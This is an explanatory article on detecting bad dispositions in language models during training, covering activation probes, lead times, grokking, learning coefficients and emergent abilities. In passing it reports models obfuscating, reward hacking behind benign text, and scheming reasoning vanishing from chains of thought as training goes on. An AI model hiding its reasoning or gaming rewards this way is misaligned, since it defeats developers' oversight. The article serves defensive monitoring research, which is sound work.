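# Monitoring AI models for bad dispositions: when they emerge in training and where they arise in the network

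## Two ways to look for a warning: across training and across layers

Language models acquire dispositions during training. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in some way across many situations, whether or not a given test reveals it. Some dispositions are bad, such as a tendency to deceive users or go along with harmful requests. Monitoring for them means measuring a model during or after training, in the hope of detecting them before the model does damage.

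Suppose a company takes a general chat model and trains it further on transcripts of insurance sales calls in which the salespeople are sometimes slightly misleading. The company wants a model that sells well, but it also wants to know before release whether the model is becoming deceptive, and not only about insurance. It can pause training periodically to test the model, or it can examine the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Which method gives an earlier warning, and which gives a more reliable one?

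Spillover from insurance to other subjects is a real possibility. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies the best-known form, *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Models that learn from insecure code or harmful medical advice can go on to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. There is some evidence of concealment too. In a risk assessment that rated the overall danger very low, Anthropic reported that its model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had shown "active obfuscation in rare cases".

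### How a model computes and how it learns

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chat models, chops text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer takes the running list for a token, computes an update, and adds the update back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write what layer $\ell$ does as

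$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the *activation* after layer $\ell$. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens, and the $\mathrm{MLP}$ part transforms each token's list separately. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) The running total is called the *residual stream*. Layers only add to it, so the activation after layer 20 is the original input plus the updates from twenty layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text, and starts again. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*.

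Learning happens over a series of training steps. In one *training step*, the model processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm calculates how each weight should change to improve the result, then adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

Models are usually trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete sequence. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The next stage is preference training, here by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more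 probable relative to the worse. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outputs that score well. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and the later stages about 9. The company with the sales transcripts is doing SFT on a model that has already been through most of these stages.

Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint, which is unusual. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the researcher Naomi Saphra says that even companies that share some of a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints. Much of the public evidence about large models therefore comes from a few open ones, or from fine-tuning runs small enough for an academic group to repeat.

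### What one can read from an activation

An activation is thousands of numbers with no labels on them. The simplest way to get something out of it is to compare averages. Collect $n_P$ prompts where some property is present (the set $P$) and $n_A$ prompts where it is absent (the set $A$), record the activation at one layer for each, average within each set, and subtract. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) this *difference in means* takes the general form

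$$d_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{P} - \bar{h}_\ell^{A}, \qquad \bar{h}_\ell^{P} = \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{p \in P} h_\ell(p), \qquad \bar{h}_\ell^{A} = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{a \in A} h_\ell(a).$$

The result is a *direction*, an arrow in activation space pointing from "absent" to "present". The score of a new activation $h$ is its projection onto this arrow, $s = h \cdot d / \lVert d \rVert$. A high score means the activation lies far toward "present".

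The standard example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, typically a harmful one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones at every layer and at several token positions. This method yields many candidate *refusal directions*, so researchers have to choose among them.

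A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. In the linear case it computes $\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a probability. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with its target, so a deception probe trained on sales calls might detect sales talk instead of deception.

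Researchers can start using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) without knowing what to look for, whereas directions and probes require them to know. An SAE learns a large dictionary of *features* $f_i$ and approximates each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few of them, $h \approx \sum_i z_i f_i$, where nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Researchers then look at which texts switch a feature on and try to name it. One feature might respond to legal language, another to characters who lie.

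All of these tools output a score, and the usual measure of how well a score works is the AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank cases, but it doesn't determine the threshold for raising an alarm.

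### Two meanings of "early"

People who study these signals often describe them as early, and the word has two quite different meanings.

A warning can come early *in training*, for example when the signal appears at step 200 and the bad behaviour at step 400. A developer who gets this warning can stop the run, fix the data or go back to a previous checkpoint.

A warning can also come early *in the forward pass*, for example at layer 8 of 32, before the model has produced its next word. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies a related kind of early warning. It found that activations often reveal reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, while the visible text still looks benign. This helps someone who wants to block an answer before a user reads it, but the model giving the answer already has the problem.

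An ordinary training step adjusts weights throughout the network, so layers 8 and 30 at step 400 belong to the same model at the same moment. Nothing in this process suggests that a disposition enters at the bottom layer and works its way up over the course of training. A reading from layer 8 of the finished sales model describes that finished model. It comes a fraction of a second before the output, but from the same point in training. The same goes for the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activation into the word predictions the model would give if it stopped there.

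Depth might still indirectly affect when a warning appears. If someone reads several layers at every checkpoint, one layer may cross the alarm threshold at an earlier checkpoint than the others. That layer could be shallow or deep, and only measurement can show which.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on data with varying proportions of incorrect answers. An SAE feature linked to a misaligned persona became active at 5% incorrect data, while evaluations detected misalignment only at somewhere between 25% and 75%. This suggests that the internal signal is more sensitive. But these percentages are shares of the data, not points in a training run, so the result doesn't show how many steps of warning a developer would get.

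### Three ways to set up the monitoring

The sales company could run a *behavioural evaluation at each checkpoint*, scoring what the model says without looking inside it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps, saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, and tested each one for coding skill and misalignment. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In 5 of the 7 runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Frequent behavioural tests can therefore be very useful, and any internal method has to do better than them.

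Alternatively, the company could skip monitoring during training and do an *internal reading of the finished model only*. This is the easiest arrangement for an outsider, who may never see another checkpoint. It can't give a warning during training, but it can still give one before release, and it may catch a disposition that the behavioural test fails to bring out.

Apollo Research's *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that the finished model may be the worst one to examine for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers don't share. A model new to scheming would probably spell out some of the reasoning in its written chain of thought and make visible mistakes. With more training, the reasoning might go unwritten and the mistakes might stop. The post tentatively estimates a somewhat better than even chance that scheming would be detectable at some point in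 training but much harder to detect at the end. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported suggestive evidence in March 2026. In one test, a model's written reasoning about overseers and graders was common late in a stretch of RL and had nearly vanished by deployment. They could not yet tell whether the model had improved or had merely stopped writing such thoughts down.

The remaining option is an *internal reading at each checkpoint*. For example, before fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues extract seven directions from the model for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, average the activations at one fixed layer, and measure how far the average has drifted along each direction. A regression fitted on earlier runs then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven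 drifts. This method doesn't require the model to write anything, whereas their behavioural test requires it to answer 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o to grade each answer twice.

That set-up uses *frozen* directions, meaning the same directions are used at every checkpoint. Refitting them each time would require new activations and remove the fixed standard for comparing checkpoints. But freezing has a drawback too, because a probe from one checkpoint tends to degrade on another, as Barez and colleagues note.

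These designs differ in both when they measure and what they measure. If a behavioural test at every checkpoint beats an internal reading of the finished model, the advantage may come entirely from testing throughout training. Finding out whether internal readings give an earlier warning requires comparing them with behavioural tests at the same checkpoints.

### Onset, lead time and robustness

That comparison needs two dates. The *onset* is the first checkpoint at which a behavioural evaluation crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The *alarm* is the first checkpoint at which the monitor crosses its own threshold. Then

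$$\text{lead time} = T_{\text{onset}} - T_{\text{alarm}},$$

counted in training steps. A positive number means that the alarm came first, and a negative number means that it came late. Nghiem and colleagues use this definition with a threshold of 6% misaligned answers, and in their runs the alarm and the onset mostly coincided. With all 72 answers gradable, four bad ones stay under that line and five cross it.

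The measured onset of a disposition is the point in training when a test first detects it. A model might have been disposed to deceive for a hundred steps before a test situation brought it out. An alarm that goes off long before the measured onset may therefore have predicted the disposition, or it may have detected an existing one sooner than the test did. The difference may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to stop a run, but it matters for anyone claiming to predict dispositions that do not yet exist.

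It also matters that the internal quantity is fixed in advance, because a developer in the middle of a training run has no finished model to study. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede behavioural ones are retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, work out which internal quantity matters, and then trace it back through the saved checkpoints.

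An early alarm is also useless if it goes off all the time. A *miss* is a bad checkpoint that the monitor fails to flag, and a *false alarm* is a good checkpoint that it flags. A monitor is *robust* if both stay rare when the data, model or training method changes. On fine-tuning datasets not used to develop it, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. Those runs used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. When the researchers switched to full fine-tuning and kept the old threshold, the monitor missed more than 21% of dangerous checkpoints. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, which means it still largely ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, but the old threshold no longer suited the new scores.

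### A small worked example

Back to the sales model. Suppose its fine-tuning run lasts 500 steps, with a checkpoint every 100, and that the network has 32 layers. At each checkpoint the company reads four layers along a frozen deception direction, rescaled so that the starting model scores 0. It also stages 200 conversations in which honesty would cost a sale, and counts the deceptive answers. Before the run it settles on layer 16 as its monitor, an alarm line of 0.50, and an onset threshold of 6%. *All the numbers in this grid are invented.*

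| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Layer 16 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Layer 32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Deceptive answers | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% |

Layer 16 crosses 0.50 at step 200, which triggers the alarm. Deceptive answers cross 6% at step 400, which marks the onset, so the lead time is 200 steps. Monitoring layer 24 instead would have given a lead time of 100 steps, and layer 32 would have given none. Layer 8, the earliest of the four in the forward pass, never triggers the alarm. If the company had checked only the finished model, it would have seen 0.86 at layer 16 and drawn the right conclusion, but 100 steps after the onset.

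The behavioural test would also have given a warning if the company had set a second, lower threshold at 3%. The rate of deceptive answers crosses 3% at step 300, which gives a lead of 100 steps. Part of the apparent advantage of internal signals can therefore come from pairing a sensitive internal threshold with a relaxed behavioural one. The only way to correct for this is to compare the two at the same false-alarm rate.

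The company also had to choose its layer beforehand. Reading all 32 layers at 50 checkpoints gives 1,600 readings, and if each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run will produce 32 false alarms on average. Searching all the readings afterwards for the earliest crossing will therefore turn up what looks like an impressive early warning, even in a harmless run.

The figure of 200 steps is accurate only to within 100 steps. The layer-16 reading was below its line at step 100 and above it at step 200, so it crossed somewhere in between. The behaviour crossed its line somewhere between steps 300 and 400. The true lead could therefore be anything from just over 100 steps to just under 300. In general, if checkpoints are $\Delta$ steps apart and the observed lead is $L$, the true lead lies between $L - \Delta$ and $L + \Delta$, assuming that each signal crosses its line once and stays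 across. If the observed lead is zero, the reading may have crossed slightly before the behaviour or slightly after it.

Sampling noise adds to that error, and saving more checkpoints doesn't remove it. If the true deception rate is 6%, the rate measured from 200 test conversations has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A different sample of conversations at step 300 might have given 6% instead of 4%.

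The spacing between checkpoints varies widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used checkpoints five steps apart, which is an eighth of a 40-step run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in midtraining and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 steps in RL. Wide spacing can hide or exaggerate a lead. If an internal signal crossed its threshold 300 updates before the behaviour did during SFT, and the crossings fell at random between checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, about seven runs in ten would show a tie and the other three would show a lead of 1,000 updates.

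A developer can locate the onset more precisely afterward by resuming training from the last checkpoint before the alarm and saving more often. Besides the weights, this requires the running averages kept by the training algorithm and the original order of the data. Without those two, the resumed run can diverge from the original, and the disposition may emerge at a different point.

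## Sudden change in small models and the theory behind it

Testing checkpoints gives an early warning only if something measurable changes before the bad behaviour appears. The clearest example of a measurable change preceding a new behaviour comes from tiny networks that learn arithmetic, and it is a major reason researchers expect to find warning signs during training.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported *grokking*, in which a small transformer can learn its training examples perfectly, do little better than chance on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly get the new ones right as well.

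In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. Every training step used the whole training set and applied *weight decay*, which pulls all the weights towards zero. The network soon got every training sum right. Its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

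The finished network does trigonometry. For a frequency $k$, it turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then adds the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, using the identity

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

and its counterpart for sines. The score it gives to a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

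$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

with weights $\alpha_k$. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency wouldn't be enough, because at $k=14$ an answer that is off by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights of 1, the correct answer scores 5, an answer off by 8 scores 1.4, and an answer off by 1 scores −2.0.

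The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's real scores. The researchers also deleted frequencies from the output and measured the *loss*, the penalty for giving the right answer too little probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

Once they knew the circuit, they could measure how much of it existed at earlier points in training. They decomposed the network's scores for all 12,769 sums into waves. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, then computed the loss. A low value means that the circuit can do the task alone. For the *excluded loss*, they removed only the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so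 removing five hardly affects them. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network now depends on the circuit, even for sums it had previously memorised.

| | Memorisation (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Clean-up (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
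| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

For about 8,000 steps, the circuit grew while the training and test losses barely moved. The network's behaviour changed abruptly afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Two measures could have tracked the long and fairly smooth development behind this change, but Nanda and colleagues cautioned that they had no general way to predict when it would come.

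### What later work did with it

The idea of a *progress measure*, a quantity that changes smoothly before a visible jump, is slightly older. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces it to 2022 work by Boaz Barak and colleagues on a different toy problem, sparse parities.

Later experiments largely confirmed the explanation of grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues described it in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the generalising circuit because it is more efficient. Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects nobody had reported, then found both. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data. Others induced or eliminated grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. But the usual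 grokking set-up repeats a small data set thousands of times under strong weight decay, and nobody has shown that its quantitative results apply to the pretraining of large language models.

A good deal of recent work looks for warnings that don't require anyone to understand the circuit first. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a network's activations lies in the five largest directions, on the grounds that grokking reorganises the network's internal geometry and not only its answers. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) goes further and predicts the time remaining. It tracks an entropy $\tilde H$, which is high when the variation spreads evenly over many directions, and fits

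$$\Delta T = C_1(\tilde H - \tilde H^*)^{1.65},$$

where $\tilde H^*$ is the level at which grokking occurs. Halving the distance to that level cuts the predicted wait to about a third. The average advance warning was about 12,000 steps, roughly half the training budget.

That figure is less useful than it sounds because it is measured from the first step at which the prediction was within 20% of the true value, and nobody can identify that step during a run. The formula explained only about half of the variance in waiting times. It was also fitted only to runs that grokked, so the fit can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

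Signals also differ in how many tasks they work on. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compared modular arithmetic, bracket matching and SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into actions. The "commutator defect", which measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, rose before grokking on all three. Another signal, a turning point in the share of variance that the largest component captures, came before grokking on the other two tasks but failed on SCAN.

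In the harshest test so far, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scored warning signals on 466 grokking runs, including runs that never generalised. A combination of signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. That lead collapsed when Howe changed the training recipe in ways that decoupled weight size from generalisation, because the change disrupted the same features that had kept false alarms down. Another signal, which needed no labels, initially gave a lead of 34,200 steps. In a follow-up with the test fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise, and it turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's intervention. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5%, because the runs that never succeeded showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before their jumps.

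### Phase transitions in language models

Something similar happens in language models, at least for one well-studied skill. Attention layers contain several *heads*, which each read from earlier tokens in their own way. Given the sequence A B C A B, an *induction head* uses the first "A B" to raise the probability of C. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th to measure how much the model gains from a longer context. This score changed sharply in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

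Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Olsson's group that supports a causal link. The group altered the architecture so that the whole circuit could fit in one layer. One-layer models then acquired a skill they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

*Developmental interpretability*, a research programme that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues launched in 2023, generalises from cases like these. Its working hypothesis is that much of a network's structure forms in *phase transitions*, the physics term for changes like the freezing of water, and that researchers can understand the finished network by studying these transitions one at a time. The safety argument is that slow change gives observers time to extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at a transition. A developer who could detect transitions would know which checkpoints to examine closely.

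How much structure forms this way is an open question. Even the induction-head jump may be less of a single event than it looks. Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that, in controlled settings, many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually and the sharp change comes from adding up their contributions.

### Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

The mathematics behind the programme is *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* lists its ingredients as a true distribution that generates the data, a model with adjustable weights, a prior distribution over those weights, and a data set. Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different functions, so that the loss around the best setting forms a bowl that curves upward in every direction. Neural networks break this assumption.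 In the model $f(x) = abx$, for example, the settings $a=2, b=3$ and $a=1, b=6$ compute the same function, and so do infinitely many others, so the bottom of the bowl is a curve along which the loss doesn't change.

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how much room there is at the bottom. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks like

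$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

leaving aside a logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

For a model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter and the coefficient is smaller, with $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first region from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. With $d$ weights and a loss that is quadratic in every direction around the minimum, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ can be thought of as an effective number of parameters, which excludes weights that have no influence on the loss.

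This matters because the theory describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. With $n$ data points, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 5$, and a complicated one has $L = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 50$. The simple solution wins until about 22,500 data points, and beyond that the complicated one wins. The learner's preference moves from one to the other over a fairly small range of $n$, although the formula itself changes smoothly. This is a phase transition in the theory's own sense. Real training follows one set of weights downhill over many steps, which is not the same as a Bayesian learner receiving more data. That the jumps seen in training are transitions of this kind is a conjecture.

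Nobody can compute a volume in billions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Starting at the trained weights $w^*$, they take many small noisy steps that stay nearby, favouring settings with low loss, and record how much higher the loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\log n.$$

In the toy case with loss $w^2$, sampling $w$ in proportion to $e^{-n\beta w^2}$ gives an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. For $w^4$, the estimate is 1/4.

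Researchers have mostly applied the method to small language models. Hoogland and colleagues found in 2025 that the estimated LLC of transformers changes direction at points that match known stages of development, including the formation of particular attention structures. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues computed separate LLCs for individual components of a two-layer transformer to track how its attention heads differentiate and specialise (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2025). This evidence is also retrospective, and Barez and colleagues know of no case where the LLC predicted a transition in advance.

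A more basic limitation for someone worried about deception is that the coefficient measures complexity. A developer might infer from a change in the LLC that something in the model has reorganised, but could not tell from the LLC alone whether the model had learned to deceive or had learned something harmless, such as French.

### Losses that start to move together

Another proposal uses only the losses on individual examples, which take little compute to record. A new skill, unlike a memorised fact, affects many examples at once. As the model begins to learn the skill, the losses on those examples might start to rise and fall together before any of them has fallen much. In 2026 Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer turned this idea into an early-warning signal.

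The calculation starts with a fixed *probe set* of examples. Over a sliding window of $W$ training measurements, it records the loss $\ell_i(t)$ on each example $i$ and forms the covariances

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_t \big(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\big).$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much the losses move along each of several independent patterns. If one eigenvalue grows much larger than the others, many losses are moving together. The signal, called the *spectral heat capacity*, is the variance of the eigenvalues. For four examples whose losses each have variance 1 and pairwise correlation $r$, the eigenvalues are $1+3r$ once and $1-r$ three times, so their variance is $3r^2$. This is 0 when the losses are independent, 0.75 when $r$ is one half, and 3 when the losses are perfectly correlated.

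Hennick and Corlouer found that the signal preceded known transitions in deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. Howe objects that they gave no lead times or false-alarm rates and didn't compare the signal with simpler ones.

Slow, steady learning could also set off the alarm. Suppose four related losses all fall smoothly from 2.0 to 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 over five measurements. Each has a variance of 0.02 and every pair is perfectly correlated, so the eigenvalues are 0.08, 0, 0 and 0. One pattern accounts for all the variance, even though nothing has jumped or is about to. One could raise the alarm threshold or subtract the trend, but the method would then have to distinguish a slow trend from the start of a fast one, which was the original problem. An alarm for gradual learning might still be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence of an approaching transition.

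Choosing a probe set is also harder for scheming than for modular addition, where a random sample of sums is enough. Someone looking for scheming would have to choose examples that would reveal it, perhaps involving oversight, tests or conflicting goals, and could easily leave out the situation that matters.

In physics, a transition may also come without warning. Before some transitions, the valley a system sits in gradually flattens, so the system fluctuates more and recovers more slowly from disturbances. In others, the system jumps from one valley to another, and neither valley needs to flatten first. If training contains both kinds of transition, a signal based on growing fluctuations may miss some of the jumps.

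### Jumps that come from the scoring

A sceptic could say that many of these jumps aren't real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones cannot predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that the sharpness mostly comes from how researchers score the models. Both papers compare models of different sizes, but the argument about scoring applies equally to checkpoints from one run.

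Suppose a test requires all ten tokens of an answer to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance that one token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
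| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the score in the top row would most likely be exactly zero, which makes the later rise look even more sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they kept the same outputs but counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

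If a test counts sabotage only when a model completes all ten steps of a plan, its score can stay at zero while the model steadily improves at each step. A signal from inside the model will then seem to give early warning, although counting completed steps might have given just as much warning.

Still, the scoring doesn't explain everything. In modular addition the test loss, which is continuous, also dropped suddenly, thousands of steps after the circuit began to form. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracked checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On four tests of exam questions and mathematics, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers rescored the two exam tests using the probability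 of the correct choice, which is continuous. The Brier score, also continuous, did improve before the threshold, but the researchers argue that such an improvement doesn't always reflect skill at the task.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that sudden jumps can come from random variation between training runs, a cause that neither side had considered. They randomly reset the last layer of a small language model 80 times and continued training each copy on the same mixture of data. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the multiple-choice format and one that had not. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. So a jump can reflect a gradual change in the *probability* that a run succeeds, even though each run either succeeds or fails. For a developer with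 a single training run, a harmless result from a smaller trial run, or from the same recipe with another random seed, is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump against a continuous score, separating easy from hard cases, varying the prompts, and looking for an internal measure that changes before the score does. Barez and colleagues cite two language-model studies that offer candidates for such a measure. In one, attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing that structure delayed the improvement. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance rose.

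### A forecast made in advance

Almost all of this evidence is retrospective, but Howe's work on induction heads is an exception. An induction head depends on a simpler component, a *previous-token head*, which passes each token information about the one before it. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. An alarm went off when the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. The onset was the point when the model became clearly better at predicting repeated text.

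The alarm came before the onset in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the runs acquired the skill (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but with a median lead of only 50 steps. The models' early, partial success at copying was almost uncorrelated with when they acquired the skill (−0.03), so in these runs a graded behavioural score could not replace a measurement of the model's internals.

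Howe then fixed the rule, including a 300-step interval in which the skill should appear, and applied it to new runs. The skill appeared within the interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms on the runs that Howe had designed so that induction could not form.

The previous-token head is in the first layer and the induction head is in the second, so in this case the shallower component also formed earlier in training. This happened because the induction head in this circuit depends on the previous-token head's output. It is not evidence that shallow layers generally change first.

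Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In a new language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the previous-token head formed even in models that could not learn induction, so the alarm was false in all 10 runs. Requiring a partial behavioural sign at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the lead of 975 steps, so the lead could not be treated as fixed. A proportional rule, in which the skill appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, worked better. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 would mean that the skill appears at around step 5,950. This rule was right in all 5 runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

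### From modular addition to deception

So internal changes can come before a sudden change in behaviour, and in one favourable case a researcher has used them to forecast it. How much of this carries over to a disposition like deception?

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted and excluded losses only because they already had the finished circuit. When they trained three networks with a different method of regularisation, varying only the random seed, each settled on its own set of key frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all three sets. Someone watching a new run would therefore not have known which frequencies to keep or delete, even if they knew the general algorithm. The researchers also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, whichever those were. This rose sharply in the clean-up phase, at the same time as the jump itself, so it didn't give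 the long warning that the restricted and excluded losses did.

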